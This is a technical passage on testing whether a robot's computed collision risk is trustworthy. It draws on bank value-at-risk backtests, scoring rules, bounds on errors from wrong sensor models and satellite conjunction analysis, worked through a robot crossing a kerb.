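Two details of the rule would also suit robots. The model forecasts losses on a fixed portfolio, but traders buy and sell during the day. The Basel Committee therefore requires two counts of exceptions, one based on actual losses and one on the losses the bank would have had if it had left its positions alone, and uses the larger. Similarly, if a human supervisor can stop a robot, counting only actual collisions credits the robot for collisions the supervisor prevented. The committee also tests each trading desk at a 2.5% level as well as at 1%. An accurate model has about six exceptions a year at the 2.5% level, which gives the evaluator more data. Near misses could also provide more data on a robot, provided its belief gives a probability for them.

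Economists have built sharper tests on the same data. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, examined one that compares the claimed rate p with the observed rate p̂ = x/T, where x is the number of exceptions in T days:

LR = 2 [ x log(p̂/p) + (T − x) log((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)) ]

The statistic is zero when the two rates agree and grows as they move apart. If the claimed rate is right and T is large, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. For 1,000 runs at a claimed rate of 1%, it exceeds 3.84 when there are 17 or more violations, or 4 or fewer. For the kerb robot, the correct p is the planned 0.4%. If the evaluator entered the 1% limit instead, the test would reject the robot more often than not, because the robot averages only 4 collisions and the test rejects counts that are too low as well as too high.

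Tests of the exception rate are weak when there is little data. In *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Lopez reports Kupiec's finding that with 250 to 500 days of data, such a test generally has no more than a 10% chance of detecting an exception rate that is off by a tenth. Lopez also notes that any test of the total number of exceptions ignores their timing, so a model can pass with the right number over a year even if they all occur in the same fortnight.

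Peter Christoffersen's test, which Lopez sets out, checks for such clusters. It estimates the rate of exceptions after an ordinary day and the rate after an exception. If the forecasts are right, the two rates are equal. A second likelihood ratio compares the fit with two separate rates to the fit with one common rate, again with a 5% critical value of 3.84. Adding it to Kupiec's statistic gives a joint test of the number of exceptions and their timing, with a 5% critical value of 5.99.

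If 1,000 crossings at a claimed risk of 1% produce exactly 10 collisions, Kupiec's statistic is zero. If those collisions came in two streaks of five, the collision rate is 0.2% after a safe crossing and 80% after a collision, and Christoffersen's statistic is 73. If the ten include one adjacent pair and are otherwise scattered, his statistic is 3.0, which is not enough to reject. With two adjacent pairs it is 9.0, which is enough. Christoffersen's test compares only neighbouring outcomes, so it would miss ten collisions on the same foggy evening if a few safe crossings separated each from the next. Lopez points out that one could specify a longer memory.

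Clusters of violations do not always show that a belief was wrong. A bank learns its loss every evening, so an accurate forecast would reflect that loss the next day and violations would not cluster. But a robot may never learn the result of a crossing. The robot without feedback faces a street that has vehicles either 20% of the time or never. Its belief of 10% is right on average, but across many such streets its collisions will cluster on the busy ones. Robots that knowingly cross at different levels of risk will also have more collisions in their riskier periods. Value at risk avoids this second problem because the forecast loss changes from day to day while the probability of exceeding it stays at 1%.

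### Scoring the probabilities

Lopez's own proposal was to stop testing for a yes or no and give each forecast a score. The scores in common use are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. Lopez used a version of the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability pₜ and the outcome cₜ, where cₜ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

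Brier score = (1/N) Σₜ (pₜ − cₜ)²

The log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened:

Log loss = −(1/N) Σₜ [ cₜ log pₜ + (1 − cₜ) log(1 − pₜ) ]

Lower is better for both scores, but their weaknesses with rare violations are nearly opposite. The robot with the duplicated reading computes a risk of 0.55% for crossings whose true risk is 2.4%, and its expected Brier score is 0.0239. A forecaster that gave them the correct 2.4% would score 0.0235, and one that always forecast zero risk would score 0.0241. The robot understates its danger more than fourfold, but its score is only 1.5% worse than the correct forecaster's. Most of the Brier score reflects how often collisions happen, which is also why evaluators cannot compare Brier scores across different roads or policies. The fault-free robot scores 0.0054 and a robot that knowingly crosses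 at 2.4% scores 0.0235, although both are perfectly calibrated.

Log loss separates the forecasts better. The faulty robot scores 0.131 against 0.114 for the correct forecaster, a difference of 15%, and the forecaster that announced zero scores infinity at its first collision. Serfling and colleagues found a similar contrast in simulation, where two settings of one planner scored 0.0138 and 0.0131 on the Brier score but 0.28 and 0.04 on log loss. But log loss is unstable. One collision at a forecast of 0.55% adds as much to the total as about 950 safe crossings, so in a short test the score depends mainly on whether one more collision occurs. A particle filter with no particle in the danger zone also reports a probability of exactly zero, which evaluators usually replace with a small number. If a collision follows, their choice of that number can decide the score.

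The number of violations also depends on how the evaluator divides up the record. Serfling and colleagues score each time step, and their controller runs at 20 steps a second. A robot that spends one second too close to a pedestrian therefore adds 20 violations in a row, which together amount to about one piece of evidence.

A reliability diagram shows calibration. The evaluator groups the forecasts by size and plots the frequency of the event in each group against the group's average forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The usual diagram is almost useless for rare violations, because all the points sit in the bottom corner. On axes that run from 0 to 100%, a group with an average forecast of 2.4% and an observed frequency of 0.55% still appears to touch the diagonal.

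The diagram becomes more informative if the evaluator plots the robot's beliefs about vehicles and includes the episodes in which the robot stayed put, since a camera can still record whether a vehicle was coming. On the road where a vehicle is coming in 20% of episodes, 1,000 episodes produce about 8 collisions instead of 4. In about 240 of those episodes, the first reading is "blocked". The robot then believes there is a 47% chance that a vehicle is coming, which predicts 113 vehicles, but the camera finds about 160. That difference is six standard deviations, whereas the collision count from the same 1,000 episodes would probably have missed the fault.

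This works because a wrong vehicle rate distorts every belief the robot has. Other faults are hard to see in the corner of the diagram. If vehicles sometimes arrive after the last reading, as in the earlier table, the risk per crossing rises from 0.55% to 1.5%, but no point on the diagram moves by as much as one percentage point.

When the belief concerns a position, such as where the robot is, the evaluator can test it at every time step without waiting for any violation. The normalised estimation error squared, or NEES, divides the squared error of the estimate by the variance that the filter reported. In two dimensions with uncorrelated errors it is

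NEES = (x error / x standard deviation)² + (y error / y standard deviation)²

and in general the reported covariance matrix takes the place of the two variances. If the belief is a normal distribution and is right, NEES follows a chi-square distribution whose mean equals the number of dimensions, here 2. Serfling and colleagues compare the whole observed distribution with that curve. A shift to the right means that the filter is overconfident, and a shift to the left means that it is underconfident. A filter that reports a standard deviation of 10 cm when its errors really have one of 20 cm produces an average NEES of 8.

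NEES uses every time step, so it doesn't run short of data when violations are rare. But rare violations depend on the tails of the belief, where NEES is weakest. Suppose a filter is right except that once in a thousand steps its estimate is five standard deviations off. The average NEES rises from 2 to about 2.02, which few evaluators would notice. If the normal belief were correct, an error that large would occur about four times in a million steps, so a limit that relied on the tail would be wrong by a factor of more than 200.

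NEES also uses only the belief's mean and spread. Suppose the office robot described by Kaelbling and colleagues assigns probability one half to each of the fourth and seventh floors. Its mean estimate is floor 5.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5 floors. The error is always 1.5 floors, so NEES is always 1, the expected average for a correct one-dimensional belief. NEES would still be 1 if the robot were always on the fourth floor, even though the belief would then be wrong.

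## How wrong does the computed cost become when the sensor model is wrong?

The planned cost for the robot at the kerb assumes that its sensor misses one vehicle in five and that its errors are independent. Designers estimate the miss rate from test data, which may have been collected in better weather or with a newer sensor. The independence assumption is built into the observation model O(o | s′, a), which does not depend on earlier readings.

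### Two faults at the kerb

Suppose the sensor actually misses 40% of vehicles. A vehicle is coming in 1,000 of 10,000 episodes, and the sensor now returns "clear" twice in 160 of those 1,000 episodes instead of 40. The robot's actual risk is 2.1% per crossing and 1.6% per episode, but it still computes 0.55% and 0.4%.

Now suppose the miss rate is 20%, as the designer assumed, but the second reading always repeats the first. A parked van, for example, might hide the same oncoming vehicle both times. The sensor misses 200 of the 1,000 vehicles on the first reading and misses them again on the second. The risk is 2.4% per crossing and 2.0% per episode, the same as with the software fault that duplicates each reading, but here the software has no bug.

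| What the sensor really does | Crossings in 10,000 episodes | Collisions | Risk per crossing | Risk per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modelled | 7,330 | 40 | 0.55% | 0.4% |
| Misses 40% of vehicles, not 20% | 7,450 | 160 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Repeats the first reading | 8,300 | 200 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Returns "clear" on 70% of empty roads, not 90% | 4,450 | 40 | 0.90% | 0.4% |

Much smaller faults would break the limit of 1% per crossing. The robot reaches that limit when the sensor's miss rate is 27%, or when the second reading repeats the first 22% of the time and is independent otherwise. If the sensor is better than its model, violations occur less often than computed.

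### What extra readings do

After n "clear" readings, the filter computes the odds of a vehicle as

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.2 / 0.9)ⁿ

If the readings are independent but the true miss rate is m, the correct odds have m in place of 0.2. The filter's odds are therefore too low by a factor of

(true miss rate / assumed miss rate)ⁿ

which is 2ⁿ for a sensor that misses 40% of vehicles. The table shows the risk per crossing for a robot that waits for n "clear" readings in a row.

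| "Clear" readings | Risk the robot computes | True risk, 40% miss rate | True risk, repeated readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.55% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.97% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 0.19% | 2.4% |

When the robot uses the wrong miss rate, each extra reading doubles the error in its computed odds but still makes it safer. If it waits for three readings, its actual risk is 0.97% per crossing and 0.64% per episode, so it stays within both limits even though it underestimates the risk eightfold.

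With repeated readings, the belief falls towards zero but the true risk stays at 2.4%. A robot that waits for ten "clear" readings computes a risk of about one in 30 million but meets a vehicle about once in 41 crossings. A designer who responds to collisions by requiring more readings will therefore fix one of these faults but not the other.

Unlike either of those errors, an error in the initial belief makes the odds wrong by a constant factor. If vehicles come in 20% of episodes and the robot assumes 10%, its odds that a vehicle is coming are too low by a factor of 2.25 before the first reading and after each one.

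### How large can the gap get?

For a single action there is a simple limit. Let b̂ be the agent's belief, b the correct belief given the same history, and c_max the largest possible cost of an action, with costs never below zero. Then

| c(b, a) − c(b̂, a) | ≤ c_max × TV(b, b̂)

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs give to the same event. The reason is that shifting some probability from a harmless state to the worst one raises the average cost by at most that probability times c_max. After two "clear" readings from the sensor that misses 40% of vehicles, the correct belief in a vehicle is 2.15% and the robot's is 0.55%. The beliefs are 1.6 percentage points apart and so are the two costs, so here the limit is exact.

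A small error in the observation model can cause a large error in the belief. Suppose the sensor can also return "fault". According to the model, it does so one time in a thousand on an empty road and never when a vehicle is coming. In reality, it does so one time in a thousand when a vehicle is coming and never on an empty road. The model's probabilities are wrong by only 0.001, yet after a "fault" reading the robot is certain that the road is empty when a vehicle is coming. The reading occurs in only one episode in 10,000, which limits the total damage. A useful bound therefore has to cover whole runs and take account of how often each history occurs.

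Let e be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the real distribution of readings and the assumed one. For the sensor that misses 40% of vehicles, e is 0.2. If the filter is exact, the planned cost is the policy's average cost in a simulator built from the agent's own model. The planned cost can therefore be wrong only by as much as the same policy's average cost differs between the simulator and the road.

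Imagine running the two side by side from the same state. Because the two distributions of readings are within e of each other, a pair of readings can be drawn, one from each distribution, that differ with probability at most e. While the readings agree, the policy takes the same action in both copies, since it depends only on the history, and the two states can move together too. After T readings, the copies have separated with probability at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ, which is at most T × e. Copies that never separate have the same cost, and copies that do separate differ by at most C_max, the largest possible total cost of a run. Hence

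| true expected cost − planned cost | ≤ C_max × T × e

At the kerb, T is 2, e is 0.2 and C_max is 1, so the bound is 0.4. The actual gap is 0.016 − 0.004 = 0.012, about 1/33 of the bound.

Most of that difference comes from facts about the road that e and T leave out. The bound adds 0.2 for each reading, but the sensor model is wrong only when a vehicle is coming, which happens in a tenth of episodes, so each reading should add 0.02. The robot takes a second reading only if the first was "clear", which in its model happens 20% of the time when a vehicle is coming, so the second term falls to 0.004 and the total to 0.024. An extra "clear" on the first reading causes a collision only if the sensor misses the vehicle again, which it actually does 40% of the time. The first term therefore falls to 0.008 and the total to 0.012, which is the exact gap.

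The gap per episode depends on more than e. In the last row of the earlier table, the sensor returns "clear" on 70% of empty roads instead of 90%. Its error is also 0.2, but the gap is zero.

Using 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ itself gives the best general bound possible from e, T and C_max alone, because some situations reach it. For example, suppose a road always has a vehicle on it, and a robot looks up to ten times and crosses at the first "clear". If the model assumes that the sensor never misses a vehicle, but it really misses 1% of the time, the planned cost is zero and the true probability of a collision is 9.6%. The looser bound gives 10%.

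The argument also works if the probabilities of the readings depend on earlier readings, so it covers the repeated reading. After one miss, the real sensor is certain to miss again, but the model's probability of a second miss is 20%, so e is 0.8. The bound T × e is then 1.6, which is useless because the robot can collide only once.

### Planning with a sensor model that is wrong on purpose

Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, proved a bound that depends on how often the robot visits states where its sensor model is wrong. A neural network that gives the probability of a camera image in each state can be too slow to run throughout planning, so their robot plans with a faster model and uses the accurate one to update its actual belief.

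For each state x, let Δ(x) be the distance between the two models' distributions of readings. For a fixed policy, the difference between its value under the accurate model and its value under the cheap one is at most

Σᵢ Vᵢ × E[ Δ(xᵢ) ]

Here Vᵢ is the largest total reward, in absolute size, that the agent could collect from step i onwards. The average is over the states that the policy would reach by step i if the simplified model were true. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues use twice the total variation distance, which can be as large as 2, because their rewards can be negative. If costs are never negative, half of the sum is enough. At the kerb, that half is the 0.024 found above, which is twice the real gap instead of 33 times.

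The visit frequencies come from the simplified model, so the planner can compute the bound without running the accurate model during planning. Before the robot sets out, the designer samples states across the environment, uses both models to compute Δ at each one, and stores the results. The robot then weights the stored values by the probability of reaching each sampled state after an action. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues prove that this estimate, computed from a particle belief, is close to the true bound with high probability if there are enough particles and samples. Their proof assumes that the filter never resamples its particles, though filters commonly do.

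The method was tested in a simulated arena where a robot has to find a gate in the bottom wall without hitting the walls. The robot's position readings are more precise near six beacons at the top. In that region, the accurate sensor model is a mixture of 1,126 normal distributions and the simpler one is a single normal distribution. The two models differed there by 0.07 to 0.12 on a scale with a maximum of 2. Over 100 runs with each model, planning with the simpler one was much faster, even including the time to compute the bound.

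They also looked at a cautious robot that chose the action with the highest guaranteed value, meaning the estimated value minus the bound. In the first half of a run, it often chose differently from a robot that ignored the bound, and it tended to steer away from the beacons. The simplified sensor model was wrong only near the beacons, where the sensor also worked best, so caution about the model drove the robot away from the region with the best sensing.

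*Simplified POMDP Planning with an Alternative Observation Space and Formal Performance Guarantees* (Kong and Indelman, 2024) extends the idea to replacing the readings themselves, for example with lower-resolution images. It uses such bounds to check whether the simplification could have changed the decision. If one action's lowest possible value is above the highest possible value of every other action, that action is also the best one under the full model.

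Adding the bound to the planned safety cost gives an upper limit on the true expected cost. But measuring Δ requires the accurate model, so Δ can't be measured when the best available model is itself wrong, as at the kerb.

### Which kinds of closeness are enough?

Total variation distance is also a strict standard for continuous quantities such as positions. If one model places a vehicle at exactly 10 metres and another at 10.001 metres, the distance between them is 1, the maximum, because the event "the vehicle is at 10 metres" has probability 1 under the first model and 0 under the second. Weak closeness is a looser standard. Two distributions are weakly close if every bounded, continuous function has nearly the same average under both, so moving all the probability by a millimetre is a small change.

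Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, asked which standard a wrong initial belief has to meet. Closeness in total variation is always enough if costs are bounded. For costs between 0 and c_max and a discount factor γ, their argument limits the gap of any fixed policy to

TV(b₀, b̂₀) × c_max / (1 − γ)

Kara and Yüksel's own theorem bounds the extra cost of using the policy that is optimal for the wrong belief instead of the truly optimal one. This extra cost is at most twice the limit on the gap. The limit on the gap is loose here too. When vehicles come in 20% of episodes and the robot assumes 10%, the beliefs differ by 0.1 and the largest total cost is 1, so the limit is 0.1, but the actual gap is 0.004.

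Weak closeness is not enough in general. In one of their examples, a sensor reports only whether a position is below 0.5. The agent believes the position is equally likely to be 0.499 or 1, but it is actually equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. The agent has to state the position, and its cost is the square of its error. It expects the sensor to separate the two cases perfectly, so its planned cost is zero. But both actual positions produce the same reading, and the agent answers 1 every time. Its average cost is 0.125, and would be the same if the agent believed 0.4999 instead of 0.499.

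An agent can make avoidable errors even when its initial belief gives every fixed region nearly the right probability. For example, a target is equally likely to be anywhere on a line, but the agent believes it can only be in alternate stripes. The sensor returns the true position half the time and a random one otherwise. When a reading falls between stripes, the agent dismisses it as noise, although half of such readings are correct. As the stripes become finer, the probability the agent gives to any fixed region approaches the right value, but its average squared error settles at 2/27, or about 0.074. The best possible is 0.0625.

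Weak closeness is enough when the sensor's distribution of readings changes gradually with the state, for example if the sensor adds normally distributed noise to a position. Kara and Yüksel's theorem also requires transitions that vary continuously, a closed and bounded set of actions, and a bounded, continuous cost. A collision cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a danger zone is not continuous, so the theorem does not cover the most common way of writing a safety constraint on a continuous position.

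The distinction matters when the designer learns a model from data. As the sample grows, the observed frequencies converge weakly to the true distribution, but if that distribution is smooth, their total variation distance from it stays at 1. The designer has to smooth the data into a density before a total variation bound can apply.

The error in the computed cost also depends on whether future costs are discounted. Kara and Yüksel give an undiscounted example in which the state doubles at every step and the sensor gives no information. An agent that believes it starts at exactly zero computes a long-run average cost of zero. If it starts a tiny distance away, the state doubles until the cost reaches its cap, and the long-run average is 1.

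Errors in the transition model do more harm because they enter at every step. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, show that the distance between the real and modelled runs grows by at most e per step, where e is now the largest error in the transition probabilities over all states and actions. Summing over a discounted run limits the gap to

c_max × e × γ / (1 − γ)²

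With γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, the total cost can't exceed 100. An error of 0.001 in the initial belief allows a gap of at most 0.1, and the same error in the transition model allows a gap of at most 9.9. The bound shrinks only if the worst error over all states and actions shrinks, so it is not enough in general for the model to become accurate at each state and action separately.

Weak closeness fails here too, and one of their examples has a large positive gap. A state starts at 1 and jumps at each step to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The model has it jump to 0.999 or −0.999 instead, and from any point other than 1 and −1 the state goes to zero and stays there. The sensor gives no information, so the agent's best guess after the start is always zero. With γ = 0.9, the planned cost is about 0.9 and the true expected cost is 9, because the model predicts that the state incurs cost for only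 one step, when it actually does so at every step.

Both papers assume that the controller knows the sensor model exactly. Kara and Yüksel point out that without this assumption, the analysis has to deal with the joint distribution of the next state and the next reading. They suggest how to proceed but leave the problem open.

A correct sensor model can repair a wrong initial belief over time. Their later review, Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, gives a condition under which this happens at a known rate. Start two filters on the same readings, one with the right initial belief and one with a wrong belief that rules out nothing possible. The expected distance between them shrinks at each step by at least the factor

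α = (1 − δ(T)) × (2 − δ(O))

whenever α is below 1. Each δ measures the smallest overlap between the distributions that two different starting states lead to, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. At the kerb, the reading distributions for a vehicle and for an empty road overlap by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The state does not change while the robot looks, so δ(T) is 0 and α is 1.7, which guarantees nothing. On a busier road, where vehicles come and go between readings, the condition would hold once the two transition distributions overlapped by more than 41%. The guarantee comes from the world forgetting where it started. It does not help with a wrong sensor model, which adds a new error at each reading.

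### How far can the sensor drift before the policy fails?

All these bounds start from a known distance between the model and reality, which a designer usually doesn't know. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a policy, a sensor model and an acceptable loss of performance, and computes the largest error in the sensor model that the policy can tolerate. The method is intended for sensors whose calibration drifts after deployment, and for policies designed for a simpler model than the one they will be used with.

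Drift is measured by a single number, δ, the most that any probability in the observation model may change. The probabilities may move up or down in all states at once, provided that those for each state still add up to 1. A reading with probability 0 in some state must keep probability 0 there. A policy tolerates a drift of δ if it stays within the acceptable loss for every sensor within these limits. The policy must have a finite memory, meaning a fixed set of internal nodes, each with an action and a rule for which node comes next after each reading. The kerb robot's policy needs four nodes: look, look again, cross and stay.

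The largest tolerable δ is easy to find because the worst case is monotonic. A drift limit of 0.2 permits every sensor that a limit of 0.1 permits, and more, so raising the limit never improves the worst case. The policy therefore passes below a single threshold value of δ and fails above it. Kraske and colleagues find this threshold by bisection, testing the midpoint of the remaining interval and discarding half each time.

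The kerb robot may collide in at most 1% of episodes. With drift δ, the worst sensor misses vehicles with probability 0.2 + δ. The robot would then collide in 4.9% of episodes at δ = 0.5, 2.0% at 0.25 and 1.06% at 0.125, all above the limit, but in only 0.69% at 0.0625. Repeatedly halving the interval between 0.0625 and 0.125 gives 0.116 as the largest drift that stays within the limit, which corresponds to a miss rate of 31.6%. The general bound of C_max × T × e would have allowed a drift of only 0.003, nearly 40 times less.

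Checking one value of δ is the hard part, and how hard depends on the kind of drift the designer wants to allow. A fixed drift changes the sensor in the same way for the whole run. A history-dependent drift can also vary with what the agent has already observed. Fixed drift is a special case of history-dependent drift, so the largest tolerable history-dependent drift never exceeds the largest tolerable fixed drift.

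Kraske and colleagues compare fixed and history-dependent drift using a rover that has to decide whether it can drive through a patch of sand. The rover can cross sand that is large and smooth or small and angular, but the other two combinations trap it. It measures size first and texture second. Suppose the sand is large and angular, which is impassable. If the rover correctly reads "large", the dangerous texture reading is "smooth". If it wrongly reads "small", the dangerous texture reading is "angular", even though that is correct. A fixed drift towards "smooth" therefore increases the danger in the first case and reduces it in the second. A history-dependent drift can increase the danger in both cases by favouring "smooth" after "large" and "angular" after "small". With δ = 0.1, the rover's worst-case score was 0.8521 under fixed drift and 0.8466 under history-dependent drift. For an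 acceptable loss of 10%, the tolerable drift was 0.1078 if fixed and 0.1006 if history-dependent.

History-dependent drift is much easier to analyse than fixed drift, even though the number of possible histories grows very quickly. Kraske and colleagues prove that the worst history-dependent drift needs to depend only on the policy's current memory node. They build a chain that alternates between two kinds of step, one in which the state moves with known probabilities and one in which a reading arrives with a probability somewhere in an interval. A standard method works backwards through the chain and picks the worst value in each interval separately, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Under fixed drift, the same unknown probability appears at several nodes, so the method can't choose the values separately. No polynomial method exists for fixed drift unless P =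 NP.

The history-dependent analysis was much faster than the fixed analysis on a benchmark in which a rover looks for valuable rocks on a grid. For a chain of 6,273 states, it took about six minutes and the fixed analysis took three and a half hours. For a larger version with 1.5 million states, the history-dependent analysis took 31 minutes. The fixed analysis ran out of memory on a different benchmark that had only 14 states but a larger number of uncertain probabilities that mattered.

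Policies varied widely in how much drift they tolerated. In the tiger problem, an agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger, and opening the wrong one carries a large penalty. For a loss of 5%, its policy tolerated a drift of only 0.003. On a rock-finding task, the policy tolerated a drift of 0.14 for the same loss, and no sensor error, however large, could make it lose more than 35%.

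They also ran several case studies:

- On a fuller version of the rover problem, with a longer safe route as the alternative, a 20% loss allowed a drift of 0.2. In 10,000 simulated runs with the worst such sensor, the rover took the longer route more often when the sand was passable, which did not stop it reaching its target. When the sand was impassable, it got stuck more often.
- A cancer-screening policy used a test that misses 20% of early cancers and raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy patients. The policy was worth 98.53 quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life. Once the acceptable loss reached about 48 of those years, even a completely unreliable test stayed within it. Kraske and colleagues put this down partly to the low probability, 0.12% without treatment, that a patient in the model gets cancer and dies of it, and partly to the years that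 the policy counts before it tests at all.
- Two inspection policies for manufactured parts each passed about one defective part in a hundred. One used a machine with 99% accuracy and the other allowed for a machine with about 90%. The policy designed for the worse machine tolerated much more inaccuracy.

Something similar to the inspection result happens at the kerb. Suppose the robot had a better sensor that missed only 4% of vehicles, and crossed after a single "clear". Its planned collision probability would still be 0.4% per episode, but it would reach the 1% limit after a drift of 0.06, about half the drift at which the two-reading policy reaches it. The two robots have the same planned cost, but a designer who expected the sensor to degrade would have good reason to prefer the one that takes two readings with the worse sensor.

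That preference depends on the readings being independent. If the second reading repeats the first, the probability of a second miss rises from 20% to 100%, a history-dependent drift of 0.8. The two-reading robot tolerates far less drift than that, while the robot that crosses after one reading is unaffected. Kraske and colleagues' history-dependent analysis covers correlated readings only when their drift stays within δ.

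Their method assumes that the transition model and the initial belief are correct. It applies to the total reward or cost of a run, so it can test the kerb robot's limit per episode but not its limit per crossing, which is an average over only the episodes in which the robot crosses. It also gives one δ for the whole sensor and doesn't show which of the sensor's probabilities matter most. At the kerb, for example, the risk per episode stays the same if the sensor's rate of returning "clear" on an empty road drifts.

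A tolerable drift is still useful because it lets an evaluator test a claim about common sensor errors instead of one about rare collisions. Supporting the 1% limit by counting collisions would take 299 episodes without one. To support a miss rate below 31.6%, the evaluator could drive 60 vehicles past the sensor. Twelve misses would be good evidence, since a sensor with a miss rate of 31.6% would miss 12 or fewer only 3% of the time. The test would have to take place in the conditions the robot will meet, and the sensor would have to read each vehicle at least twice. Only the 12 vehicles missed the first time would give any information about whether the sensor misses the same vehicle twice in a row.

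## Can worse data make a dangerous situation look safe?

If the data are poor enough, a belief can mislead even when the sensor model is right. Suppose the robot at the kerb moves to a quiet road, where a vehicle is coming in only 0.5% of episodes, and its sensor breaks so that the readings carry no information. The designer corrects the observation model to reflect this, so the robot's belief that a vehicle is coming stays at 0.5% whatever the sensor reads. That is within the limit of 1% per crossing, so the robot crosses every time and hits all 50 of the vehicles that come in 10,000 episodes. With the working sensor it would have hit about 2, because a single "blocked" reading would have raised its belief to 3.9% and kept it at the kerb.

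The 0.5% figure is correct and the robot stays within its limit, but it has lost the only evidence that could have stopped it. Satellite operators have argued about a version of this problem for roughly twenty years.

### How uncertainty lowers a collision probability

Radars and telescopes track objects in orbit, and a filter uses the tracking data to estimate each orbit and the likely error in that estimate. When two objects are expected to pass close to each other, analysts work in the plane perpendicular to their relative motion. Let D be the estimated miss distance in that plane, R the combined radius of the two objects, and S the standard deviation of the position error, assumed here to be the same in every direction. The objects collide if the true miss distance is less than R.

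The analysts' belief about the true position of one object relative to the other is a normal distribution centred on the estimate. The computed collision probability is the share of that distribution that falls within a circle of radius R. If S is much larger than R, this is roughly the area of the circle times the density there:

P ≈ (R² / 2S²) × exp(−D² / 2S²)

As S grows, the exponential term rises because a wider distribution reaches further towards the circle, but the term in front falls because the circle covers a smaller part of that distribution. For a given D, their product is largest when S = D/√2. The table shows the result for objects with a combined radius of 10 m and an estimated miss distance of 500 m.

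| Position uncertainty S | Computed collision probability |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 in 50 million |
| 200 m | 1 in 18,000 |
| 354 m | 1 in 6,800 |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 23,000 |
| 5,000 m | 1 in 500,000 |

NASA's usual threshold for a manoeuvre is a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, so an operator who followed it would move the satellite only if S were between about 240 m and 590 m. Engineers call the fall in probability beyond the peak "probability dilution". It can affect anything that has to avoid a small obstacle in a poorly known position, including a robot.

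A low probability can therefore arise in two ways. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, explain this with two cars in a large car park. If we know the cars are on opposite sides, we can be confident they are not next to each other. If we know only that both are in the car park, they are still unlikely to be next to each other, but only because the car park is large.

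Dilution also puts a ceiling on the probability. The highest value comes from an estimate of a direct hit, D = 0. The distance r between the true position and the estimate then has density (r/S²) exp(−r²/2S²), and integrating from 0 to R gives

P_max = 1 − exp(−R² / 2S²)

At S = 10R this is 1 − exp(−0.005), or just under 0.5%, so the analyst will be at least 99.5% sure of a miss whatever the tracking data show, even if the objects are about to collide. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) points out that ratios of S to R above ten are normal. Satellites are metres across, while their position errors are usually hundreds of metres and can reach kilometres in predictions made more than a week ahead.

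### How often a real collision would raise the alarm

Operators know that calculated collision probabilities tend to be small, which is why NASA acts on a probability as low as 1 in 10,000. Balch and colleagues examined how well such a low threshold compensates for this. They assumed that two objects were going to collide head-on and worked out which estimates the tracking data might produce.

The estimates scatter around a miss distance of zero, and the chance that one exceeds D is exp(−D²/2S²). Putting this into the formula for P gives the chance that the computed probability exceeds a threshold τ:

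chance of an alarm ≈ 1 − 2τS² / R²

Once this expression reaches zero, no alarm is possible. Balch and colleagues used τ = 4.4 in 10,000, the level at which NASA's analysts then classed an event as high risk. A head-on collision has a 91.2% chance of raising the alarm at S = 10R, a 64.8% chance at S = 20R, and no chance above S = 33.74R (the ceiling formula gives 33.71R). For two objects with a combined radius of 5 m, the alarm can't sound unless S is below about 170 m.

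Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, applied the same calculation to the records of three missions from 2021 to 2024, using the 1 in 10,000 threshold and the data available one day before each close approach. On average, the alarm would have sounded for 71% of head-on collisions with the Terra satellite, 70% with NOAA 20 and 39% with the Fermi space telescope. They also added up the computed probabilities before and after the manoeuvres that the threshold would require. By this second method, the manoeuvres removed 91% of Terra's collision risk, 20 percentage points more than the alarm rate supports. The two methods roughly agreed for the other two missions.

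Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem, because the right threshold varies between encounters. To catch 90% of head-on collisions, τ would have to be 0.05 × R²/S².

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues proved that something similar happens with any belief that has a bounded probability density over a continuous quantity. For any true value of the quantity, any level of confidence below 100% and any probability below 1, some false statement about the quantity will receive at least that level of confidence with at least that probability.

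To prove this, suppose the chosen level is 99%. With the chosen probability, the density that the data produce stays below some fixed bound. Some region around the true value is so small that it then contains at most 1% of the belief. The false statement "the true value is outside this region" therefore receives at least 99%, because any probability not assigned to a statement goes to its negation.

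The proof holds for any amount of data, although better data requires a smaller region. Only someone who knows the truth can draw the region, and many of the resulting false statements do not matter, such as the statement that a temperature is not within a millionth of a degree of its actual value. Balch and colleagues accept that users have to check case by case whether the affected statements matter. They do matter for satellites, because the sizes of the objects fix the region, and the true position lies inside it whenever there is going to be a collision.

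In *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018), Carmichael and Williams found the result worrying because statisticians readily rely on the agreement between Bayesian and other methods in large samples, even when their own samples are small.

Balch and colleagues argue that worse data can make a dangerous situation look safe when ignorance is treated as if it were random variation. They imagine a tumbling satellite that is on course for a certain collision and has a thruster that can only push it in a random direction. Stronger pushes would make a collision less likely, so a wider distribution of possible positions would reflect a real drop in risk. Worse data about a fixed orbit produces the same spread without moving the satellite.

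### Calibrated on average, wrong about the collisions

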